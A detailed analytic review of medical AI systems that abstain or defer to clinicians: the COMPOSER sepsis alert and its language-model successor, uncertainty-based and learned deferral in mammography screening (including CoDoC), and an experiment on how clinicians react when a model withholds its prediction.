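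COMPOSER's stored sets do not meet the exchangeability condition, because Shashikumar and colleagues did not draw them at random. They chose training windows by how much data was missing and how large the model's error was, and tuned the limits on a score that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. Ordinary patients' records have gaps and ambiguities, so they will often look unusual next to this selection. In every test cohort, including patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, COMPOSER rejected at least 13.6% of the non-septic windows. The 5% threshold is therefore a tunable setting rather than a reliable error rate. An "indeterminate" result may also mean that the patient is unfamiliar, that laboratory results are missing, or that the case resembles ones the model gets wrong.

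### The validation of 2021

Shashikumar and colleagues developed COMPOSER with records from San Diego and tested it on later patients there and on patients at Emory University Hospital. The study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments, about 92,000 of them in the training set. Across more than 6 million windows, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the non-septic ones and 8% of the septic ones as indeterminate.

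A rejected window is less serious than a rejected photograph in a screening programme, because COMPOSER assesses the patient again an hour later. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic windows rejected. Wardi, an emergency physician, told Physician's Weekly that the "indeterminate" label was like a doctor saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data.

The main result was that false alarms fell by 77% to 85% compared with a baseline neural network. In Emory's intensive care units, the rate fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient per hour. For a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to just under one.

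Abstention probably did not cause most of the roughly 85% fall in false alarms. The baseline was a plain two-layer network, so it lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements as well as its conformal test, and the paper's main text includes no run of COMPOSER with only the conformal test switched off. The published rates do allow a rough check. The baseline raised false alarms on 33% of non-septic windows at Emory's intensive care units, while COMPOSER rejected at most 27.8% of non-septic windows in any intensive care cohort. Abstention alone could therefore have produced the whole fall only if nearly every rejected window would otherwise have caused a false alarm. That is implausible, since Shashikumar and colleagues point out that missing data can lead to a low score, and a low score raises no alarm.

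The size of the fall in false alarms is hard to reconcile with the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are correct. The baseline's value in those units was 23.0%. If false alarms had fallen by 85.5% while the number of correct alarms stayed the same, it should have risen to about 67%, but Shashikumar and colleagues report 24.3%. In Emory's emergency department, it should have risen from 13% to about 40%, but they report 13.4%. The most likely explanation is that the two measures count alarms by different rules. Positive predictive value, which barely changed, is the more useful measure for a hospital that wants to know how often a nurse responding to an alarm will find a real case.

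It is also unclear how the rejected windows are counted in these scores. Suppose the system processes 1,000 non-septic windows, rejects 200 and raises false alarms on 60. If the rejected windows are left out, the system is right on 740 of 800, or 92.5%. If they count as windows without an alarm, it is right on 940 of 1,000, or 94%. The performance table covers about 4.9 million windows, over a million fewer than the total, but the missing ones could be rejected windows or training data.

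COMPOSER's advantage over the commercial sepsis alarm San Diego was already using, made by the records company Epic, depended on the ward. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, where the hospital later installed COMPOSER, the two systems had almost the same false alarm rates, at 0.047 and 0.05 per patient per hour. But COMPOSER's alarms came earlier there, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

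*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports errors with and without a conformal step for a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die. Without the conformal step, the model made 1,449 errors on 4,187 patients. With it, the model passed 1,229 patients to a clinician and made 438 errors on the rest. Abstention alone cannot account for this drop, because the model would have had to be wrong about 1,011 of the 1,229 patients it passed on. That is an error rate of 82%, far worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, so the conformal step must also have changed some of the answers the model still gave. At other hospitals, the share of patients who needed a clinician's review rose from 29% to 39%.

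### An abstention that nobody receives

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. Their figures help to explain why, since sepsis was rare in both groups and the label alone would give a nurse little reason to act. Only between 1% and 2% of indeterminate windows were septic, compared with between 0.4% and 1.2% of windows that got a score but no alarm. The indeterminate rate was low because only about 3% of all windows were septic and COMPOSER rejected septic windows less often than others.

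They suggest dividing indeterminate cases into types that call for different responses. For example, a patient with many missing results might need more laboratory tests. They also propose that engineers track the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases and adjust the model when the rate rises. Tracking the rate seems more promising, because a change can reveal a new kind of patient or a broken data feed even when no single case is informative.

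The alert that the hospitals adopted includes neither suggestion. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two San Diego emergency departments from December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, a warning appeared with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already in progress or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses saw 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. They chose to notify a doctor in over half of cases and left about 6% unanswered.

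An indeterminate patient had no score and so could not trigger this warning. Boussina and colleagues mention no other display for such patients, so a nurse would apparently have seen nothing, just as for a low-risk patient. This is abstention without deferral, because the system doesn't alert staff that it has left the decision to them. It may be reasonable when staff are already watching for sepsis by other means. But it could also lead to automation bias if nurses come to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is safe.

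### Fewer deaths, for reasons the study could not separate

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the alert with 1,152 from the five months after it. In the second period, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical forecast based on season, patient mix and earlier trends had predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to 22 fewer deaths than forecast, a relative fall of 17%.

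The death rate before the alert was 10.3%, so the unadjusted fall was 0.8 percentage points, or about 8%. The rest of the estimated effect depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The study had no comparison group during the same months because both departments used the alert. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere.

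Some evidence supports a plausible mechanism. Compliance with the recommended package of sepsis treatment rose from 48% to 53%, and patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. But nurses presumably did so more often for obviously ill patients, who might have got antibiotics quickly anyway. The hospitals had also surveyed and trained the nurses and given them frequent feedback, which could have improved care without any algorithm.

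The alert may also have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both for milder cases. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, which would lower the death rate if the additional patients were less ill. However, patients were similarly ill in both periods, so the change in who was counted probably explains little of the fall in the death rate.

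The study can't show that abstention caused the fall, because every patient in the second period was subject to the whole system and no group had the same alert without the conformal test. The "indeterminate" label is meant to spare patients *without* sepsis from false alarms, but Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate what happened to those patients.

### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

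*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER's successor, COMPOSER-LLM, which gives patients with uncertain scores a second assessment. A score of 0.75 or more raises an alarm directly, and a score below 0.5 raises none. For scores in between, an open-weight language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a history of substance abuse. It repeats each search three times and takes the majority answer.

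The language model doesn't make the diagnosis. A separate calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. It multiplies how common each condition $D$ is by how often each observed sign $s_i$ occurs with it:

$$P(D\mid s_1,\dots,s_m)\propto P(D)\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(s_i\mid D).$$

Suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common, fever occurs in 60% of sepsis cases and 5% of heart failure cases, and breathlessness occurs in 40% and 80%. For a patient with both signs, multiplying the rates gives 0.24 for sepsis and 0.04 for heart failure, so sepsis is six times as likely. The system raises an alarm if sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the notes also suggest a bacterial infection. When Shashikumar and colleagues prompted the language model to decide directly whether a patient had sepsis, it found only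 34% of the cases.

In a test on past patients, COMPOSER-LLM raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity, the share of septic patients with a correct alarm, stayed at about 72%. The positive predictive value was then 58.2% over six weeks in *silent mode*, in which the system processed live data without showing staff its alerts. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* shows how much these figures depend on the range of scores sent to the language model.

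| Scores sent to the language model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% |

The scoring rule favoured the new system. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five conditions, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if sepsis was in first place. If a nurse got an alert that listed sepsis third for a non-septic patient, it would not count as a false alarm. Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of these patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of the alerts might have been useful even though the patients did not have sepsis.

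The range from 0.5 to 0.75 measures closeness to the alarm threshold, not a shortage of training data. A patient unlike any in the training set may well score 0.9 or 0.1, and only the conformal test, which the new system keeps as a separate step, could keep that score from being used. The language model helps because the notes contain information that the original inputs lacked. It doesn't help indeterminate patients, because they have no score to place in the range. The evaluation couldn't have shown how they fared, since it included only patients with at least one score above 0.5.

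### Later use

The hospitals switched to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, a conference abstract from May 2026, compares the following eight months with the period before. Staff dismissed 18–22% of alerts with "no infection suspected", down from 25–30%, and the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The dismissal rate measures whether staff accepted the alerts rather than whether the alerts were right. The number of alerts also rose, from about 127 a month to 247, but Boussina and colleagues had counted 235 a month in the first period, so the count of 127 may be incomplete.

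Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER to sort 34,087 emergency patients into "probable" and "possible" groups by their risk of sepsis, with no indeterminate group for patients the model could not assess. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) describes newer work at the same hospitals, but it concerns AI assessments of the care septic patients received, not the alarm.

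In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a competing system from Bayesian Health. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes it as the first of its kind. COMPOSER does not appear to have a similar clearance. Clairyon now offers COMPOSER as its predictive model, and in June 2026 its partner SEQSTER announced plans to expand COMPOSER's use across the United States, citing a "proven 17% reduction in sepsis mortality". Boussina and colleagues had written that their study did not allow definitive conclusions about cause, and called for randomised trials at several hospitals.

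## Breast screening in which the AI reads only some mammograms

When COMPOSER labels a patient indeterminate, nobody takes over the case. Breast screening avoids this problem because radiologists are already there to read the images. In several European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a further reading settles disagreements. The radiologists *recall* women with suspicious images for more tests. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so most readings find nothing wrong, and many programmes are short of radiologists.

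The programmes also keep each reader's decision and any later diagnosis, including *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds. Researchers can use these records to simulate different ways of dividing mammograms between an AI model and radiologists. The simplest is to send radiologists the mammograms for which the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A learned deferral rule also estimates how well the radiologists would do.

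### Two radiologists when the AI is unsure

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, describes a simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. They used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in the national screening programme. Their model finds suspicious regions, estimates how likely each is to be malignant and combines the results into a score for the whole examination. It also gives an uncertainty estimate, and if this is above a set limit, two radiologists read the mammogram. Otherwise, the decision to recall the woman depends only on the AI's score.

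The team compared eight uncertainty measures, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*. Some used the spread of repeated Monte Carlo dropout runs and others used only the output probability. The researchers tuned both thresholds on half of the data. They wanted to send as few examinations as possible to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. Three measures made such a split possible, and the best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. The other half of the data gave these results:

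| Strategy | Examinations read by radiologists | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI alone when confident | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| AI alone for everyone | 0% | 52.8 | Similar, by design |

A difference of 0.1 per 1,000 is roughly two cancers in about 20,700 test examinations. In the examinations where the AI was confident, it found 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for double reading at the same specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The difference was not statistically significant, but these examinations included fewer than 80 cancers, so the significance test could easily have missed a real difference.

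The AI would have confidently missed only one cancer that screening had found. It was an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the first radiologist had also judged her mammogram normal. The AI's prediction for her had an entropy of 0.57 bits, the entropy of a 13% probability. On its own, the AI would also have missed invasive cancers in two other women, but the entropies of those predictions were 0.86 and 0.98 bits, so radiologists would have read the images.

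The Dutch team's best measure is a form of total entropy, which can be low however few relevant examples the model has learned from. The AI could give a cancer unlike any in its training data a 2% probability of being malignant, and would then clear it. The uncertainty estimate also covers only the regions the model picks out, so a tumour it overlooks does not raise the estimate. The dropout measures, which might respond better to scarce data, did no better in this study. That fits Bernardino and Aparicio's finding that entropy catches more errors than disagreement does. But all the Dutch images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the study could hardly test how well each measure recognises unfamiliar images.

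Under a more conventional rule, in which the AI clears low-scoring examinations and radiologists read the rest, radiologists still had to read 91.1%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the uncertainty measure, because the hybrid rule also lets the AI recall women by itself, and those recalls can make up for cancers it misses. An AI that can only clear women may miss cancers that double reading found, and it can never find one that double reading missed.

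Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, but the AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications* quotes a variant suggested by the researchers, in which the AI works alone only on confident, low-suspicion examinations. Radiologists would then also read the examinations that the AI would have recalled on its own, about 4.5 per 1,000, which would raise their share from 61.9% to about 62.4%. It is less clear whether they would agree to recall the women whose cancers only the AI had spotted.

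The rule also leaves radiologists with the harder cases. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was unsure about. Reading 38% fewer mammograms may therefore save less than 38% of their time, though the study did not measure time. The simulation also reuses decisions that radiologists made when they were reading every mammogram, and they may decide differently once they know that a model has deferred to them.

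### Setting thresholds when readers are short

A programme with too few radiologists has to decide which mammograms radiologists can skip. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several cut-offs on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. Double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. Having the AI clear examinations scored 1 to 5 halved the radiologists' reading and lowered detection to 0.60%, a loss of about 12 cancers. Extending this to scores 1 to 9 removed at least nine-tenths of the reading and lowered detection to 0.53%, a loss of nearly 100.

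Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out which cases to review under a fixed budget. If the model gives a probability $p$ of "yes" and picks the more likely answer, it is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. A perfect reviewer removes that risk, so the best policy is to review the cases with $p$ closest to 50%.

This holds only when both kinds of error are equally serious. Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. For a woman whose probability of cancer is $p$, the expected loss is then $20p$ if the AI clears her and $1-p$ if it recalls her. The AI chooses the option with the lower expected loss, so a review is most useful where the two are equal, at $p=1/21$, or about 5%. At 50%, the AI should recall her without a review. Muric and Minton note that their framework can handle errors of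 unequal seriousness, but they do not pursue this. They also assume perfect calibration and reviewers who never err, although radiologists do make mistakes.

### Results from live programmes

The strongest evidence on routing comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. A commercial AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Interval cancers, which include those that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial supports using a score to decide which mammograms get a second reading, but it does not show that the first reading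 is unnecessary, since at least one radiologist read every image.

A prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women let the AI classify low-risk mammograms as normal by itself. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut radiologists' work by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000, so the programme recalled seven more women for each additional cancer. The radiologists also had AI support on the mammograms they did read, which probably explains the extra cancers, since classifying a mammogram as normal cannot detect cancer.

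British researchers have tested more cautious arrangements. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the case for one, two or three senior readers reviewed it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without affecting care. The live data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold had to be reset. England began a far larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

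The Swedish and Spanish studies routed mammograms by a risk score. Neither tested a separate measure of the model's uncertainty, so Verboom's rule still lacks the prospective trial she has called for.

### Deferring when the expert is more likely to be right

A threshold on uncertainty ignores the possibility that the radiologists are even less reliable than the model on the same image. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the fewest errors result from comparing the two. Let $Y$ be the true label and $M$ the expert's decision. The ideal rule is to defer when

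$$P(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(Y=k\mid x).$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this case, and the right side is the model's. If the rule also includes a penalty for using the expert's time, a case is deferred only when the expert's chance exceeds the model's by more than that penalty. A programme with few readers can raise the penalty until they can handle all the deferred cases.

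Suppose a model gives a woman with an unusual mammogram an 80% probability of cancer, and double reading was right on 70% of similar mammograms. A threshold rule that requires 90% confidence sends her mammogram to two radiologists. The learned rule leaves the decision to the AI, which recalls her. Among 100 such women, the AI would misjudge about 20 and the radiologists about 30. Conversely, if the AI is 95% sure that a mammogram is normal but radiologists are right about such images 99% of the time, the threshold rule leaves the decision to the AI and the learned rule sends the mammogram to the radiologists.

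Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Mozannar and Sontag train a network to compare them. It has one output $q_k$ for each label and an extra output for "defer", and together they add up to 1. For a training case with true label $y$ and recorded expert decision $m$, the network minimises

$$-\log q_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training always rewards a high output for the correct label. When the expert was right, it also rewards a high output for "defer", which leaves less for the label. For the woman in the example, the ideal outputs are $0.8/1.7=0.47$ for cancer, $0.2/1.7=0.12$ for no cancer and $0.7/1.7=0.41$ for deferral. The output for cancer is highest, so the AI decides the case itself. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible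 average loss will follow the ideal rule when it does.

Training both parts together also lets a limited model specialise. In one illustration, the model can draw only a straight line between two classes, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the model well to the smaller one. But the model may then be useless on the larger group when the expert is unavailable.

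### CoDoC: learning from scores and past readings

Hospitals often cannot retrain a commercial diagnostic model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, a separate deferral system, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

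CoDoC uses these to estimate what deferral would gain and lose at each score. Suppose one range of scores contains 10% of all cancers and 5% of all healthy women, and the AI clears everyone in it. Clinicians would recall 60% of those cancers and 20% of those healthy women. Deferring this range to them would therefore find another 6% of all cancers and wrongly recall another 1% of all healthy women. CoDoC would defer it unless its designers valued specificity more than six times as highly as sensitivity, the share of cancers found.

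Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on past readings. The British test set included 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Setting | Sensitivity: clinicians, then CoDoC | Specificity: clinicians, then CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| UK double reading, tuned for fewer false alarms | 67.6%, 68.3% | 96.1%, 96.9% |
| UK double reading, tuned to find more cancers | 67.6%, 71.0% | 96.1%, 95.1% |
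| US single reading, different AI | 96.7%, 96.7% | 84.5%, 90.9% |

The headline result is that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% and radiologists' work by 66% in the UK. The specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by closer to a fifth, which is still a large gain. The setting that finds more cancers looks less attractive, because it would find about 14 more among these women but cause roughly 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, but false alarms rose by about a quarter.

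In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. For the two strongest, the researchers trained the deferral rule on the test data and let it defer up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule brought almost no improvement. No rule that uses only the confidence score could have helped these two systems much, because the radiologists were not much more accurate than the AI at any given score.

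Like entropy, CoDoC does not account for how many similar cases the model was trained on. It sends two mammograms with equal scores to the same reader, even if the model's training data included thousands like the first and none like the second.

### Too few records of either reader

For a rare kind of case, a learned rule has to compare two poor estimates, one of the readers' accuracy and one of the model's. Suppose the readers' 70% in the worked example came from ten similar mammograms, of which double reading got seven right. Under a uniform prior, their true accuracy then has a 95% probability of lying between 39% and 89%, and about a one-in-six chance of exceeding the model's 80%. If they had got nine right, the estimate would have been 90% and the rule would have sent the woman's mammogram to the radiologists. The model's 80% is just as uncertain, because the model had few such mammograms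 to learn from.

Large datasets help less with this than their size suggests, because few of the cases are cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the British deferral rule to 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. The American rule in the table had 26 cancers for tuning and about 30 for testing, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means 29 out of 30. With so few cancers, many thresholds look equally good. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which gave better results than a plain search for thresholds when the tuning set was small and nearly identical results when it was large. Smoothing assumes that cases with similar scores behave alike, which may not hold for an unfamiliar cancer.

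CoDoC adapted to an American population on which the diagnostic AI had not trained. After tuning on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, it raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over single reading (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2). Dvijotham and colleagues report that 40 local cases were enough for some improvement. A random 40 would contain less than one cancer on average, so a hospital would presumably have to choose the cases to include cancers. The British rule also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not learned from.

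Asking radiologists how sure they are avoids the need to estimate their accuracy from records. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles by letting the AI settle cases on which the radiologist was uncertain. Four junior radiologists in Iran each read 300 cases. Taking the more serious of the radiologist's and the AI's verdicts in uncertain cases raised the AUC from 83.0% to 88.4%. However, the researchers had left out every case that experts first labelled "probably benign", so the test lacked many of the mammograms most likely to cause doubt.

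A programme can also switch policies when there is little evidence for a learned rule. It would compare the AI with the radiologists on familiar mammograms and send unfamiliar ones to double reading regardless of how the two compare. If it required at least 100 similar records to use the learned rule, for example, two radiologists would read the mammogram of the woman in the worked example. They might still do worse than the AI, but they can look at earlier images or order another test.

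The signal that triggers the switch has to suit the problem. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested systems for film recommendations, online shopping and clinical triage that act on a model's output when confidence is high and otherwise fall back on a default such as manual review. Where the main problem was sparse data, accuracy on the cases the model still handled rose almost steadily as the confidence threshold went up. On film ratings whose patterns had changed over time, a count of past observations worked no better than abstaining at random. Disagreement between models and signals of how recent the data were did better, though accuracy still fell at one or two steps as the threshold rose. A screening unit with a new machine faces the same problem, because thousands of old records will make a mammogram look familiar even though the images have changed.

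Doku also proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy as long as no confidence band is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. A programme can check this condition on its own data. Suppose the model is right on 90% of cases with confidence between 70% and 80%, but on only 85% of those above 80%. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% would then send the more accurate group to radiologists and leave the model with the less accurate one. Band and colleagues' single network had a similar problem on the Indian retinal images.

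Once a programme adopts any of these rules, radiologists no longer read the mammograms that the AI handles alone, so nobody learns whether they would have done better. The programme could check by sending radiologists a random sample of these mammograms, but the evidence would accumulate slowly. If the Dutch rule covered 100,000 examinations and radiologists also read 2% of those assigned to the AI, they would see about 760 extra mammograms, with seven or eight cancers among them.

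## Clinicians told that the model defers to them

The Dutch screening simulation and the tests of CoDoC both reused decisions that radiologists had made before any model deferred to them. Most evaluations of deferral work similarly. Researchers collect answers from people and from a model on the same cases, then calculate how the team would have done if the model had kept some cases and passed on the rest. The calculation assumes that people who are told the model has withheld its answer decide as they would with no model at all. Researchers can then take the operator's error rate on deferred cases from old records and treat it as fixed in the formula for team error.

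Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Clinicians who learned that the model had withheld a prediction failed to give needed treatments more often than when they worked without AI.

### Three decisions for every patient

The patients had acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath that doctors often treat incorrectly. The usual causes, with their standard treatments, are pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and the chronic lung disease COPD (steroids). A patient may have several of these conditions or none, so each patient requires three separate yes-or-no decisions, and the model made a prediction for each.

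Jabbour and colleagues built 45 cases from real patients' records, with histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to establish the causes. Each clinician treated nine patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw the model's scores for all three conditions, from 0 for unlikely to 100 for likely. The other 134 saw the same display, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any score the researchers had chosen to withhold. Three of the six patients had at least one such score.

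Before they could continue, the deferral group had to confirm what the message meant by ticking a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

These are the results for the conditions marked for withholding, where the model was nearly always wrong:

| | Without AI | Wrong prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
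| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Compared with unaided cases, wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, which is automation bias. When the model deferred, accuracy was seven points below the unaided level. That gap was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that there was no gap. The reported tests compare each AI condition with the unaided cases, so they also don't establish that accuracy was higher with deferral than with wrong predictions.

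Deferral changed the kinds of error clinicians made more clearly than it changed their accuracy. It removed almost all the overtreatment that wrong predictions had caused, but none of the undertreatment. Among 100 patients who needed a treatment, unaided clinicians would have withheld it from 31, and clinicians told that the model had deferred would have withheld it from 42. This difference was significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. Deferral still looks better than showing the wrong prediction, because it spared 14 in 100 patients an unneeded treatment and denied only one more in 100 a needed one.

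Two features of the study weaken the finding about undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, and deferral brought clinicians' accuracy back to 62%, almost exactly its starting level. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant.

The other weakness is that clinicians always treated the patients without AI before treating others with it. The study randomized only which kind of AI display they saw afterwards, and the two groups missed treatments at nearly the same rate, 41% and 42%. Fatigue, or simply having a decision tool on the screen, could have raised both rates. Fatigue alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, because missed treatments fell slightly over the same period for the conditions that the model mostly got right. But clinicians had correct predictions to help them with those conditions,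 so the fall doesn't rule out fatigue. A third group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether fatigue raised the rates.

### Clinicians who had used such tools before

Missed treatments rose mainly among the 181 clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Their rate of missed treatments went from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 clinicians with earlier experience, it went from 35% to 37%, and their treatment accuracy was 61% in both conditions. Practice may teach people to read a deferral correctly, but this comparison does not establish this.

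The evidence for this is thin. The split was exploratory, and only 37 of the experienced clinicians saw the deferral message. The 95% interval for their rate of missed treatments runs from 24% to 52%. Clinicians counted as experienced if they had interacted with a clinical decision support tool at least once, and 18 of the 37 said they used one rarely or never. The experienced clinicians were also older, and more of them were physicians rather than physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The difference nearly disappears in diagnosis, where missed diagnoses rose from 40% to 45% in the experienced group and from 39% to 47% in the other.

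### Withholding with the answers in hand

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by comparing the model's 135 predictions with the known diagnoses, not by using an uncertainty signal. They marked 28 to withhold, of which about three (11%) were correct, and they allowed this because no real detector would be perfect. The main text describes a mechanism that withholds every wrong prediction, but the appendix gives 91% accuracy for the other 107, so about ten wrong predictions would still have been shown.

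This choice let the experiment measure the human response separately from the quality of the detector. The results therefore do not show whether an ensemble or a conformal test could have found the wrong predictions. They also do not show how clinicians respond when a model abstains because its training data included few similar patients. The message gave no reason, and clinicians might have reacted differently if it had given that one.

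A real detector would withhold many more correct predictions, and this makes the human response more costly than it first appears. On conditions that the model mostly got right, showing its predictions raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%. Hiding a correct prediction therefore costs about five points, if clinicians then decide as they would unaided. Hiding a wrong one should gain 12 points under the neutral assumption, but gained only five in the experiment. Let $w$ be the share of withheld predictions that are wrong. Withholding improves accuracy when

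$$12w>5(1-w)\quad\text{under the neutral assumption},\qquad 5w>5(1-w)\quad\text{with the measured response}.$$

The first condition holds once 29% of the withheld predictions are wrong, while the second requires 50%. If clinicians also lose seven points when the model withholds a correct prediction, the requirement rises to 71%. These figures rest on estimates with wide intervals and count both kinds of error equally. Still, a detector whose withheld predictions were wrong 30% of the time would just pass in a simulation and would probably lower accuracy on a ward.

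### Why a deferral might lead to fewer treatments

One explanation Jabbour and colleagues offer is that clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Clinicians may have assumed that the model would have flagged pneumonia if it had detected signs of it. The required statement was meant to prevent this inference, but people can tick the right box and still draw it when they are looking at a patient.

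Their other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia thinks about heart failure, and may stop looking for other causes once it seems to explain the symptoms.

The diagnoses fit both accounts. With deferral, clinicians diagnosed the condition less often both in patients who had it (54%, down from 61%) and in patients who did not (21%, down from 28%). They became more reluctant to diagnose it but no worse at telling the two groups apart. The treatment decisions fit less well, because clinicians treated fewer of the patients who needed treatment but just as many of those who did not, which neither account predicts by itself. The intervals are wide enough that the difference between the diagnosis and treatment patterns may be noise.

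An experiment that hid all three predictions for some patients could separate the explanations. If clinicians read a deferral as "probably absent", they should still undertreat these patients, but if the visible predictions draw their attention away, undertreatment should disappear when all three are hidden. Researchers could also vary the predictions that remain visible, because availability bias should be worst when the other two scores are high and weak when both are low. A simpler check would be to ask clinicians, after each deferral, what they think the model predicted. The existing data can't do much to separate the explanations, because at least 18 of the 23 patients with a withheld prediction had exactly one withheld.

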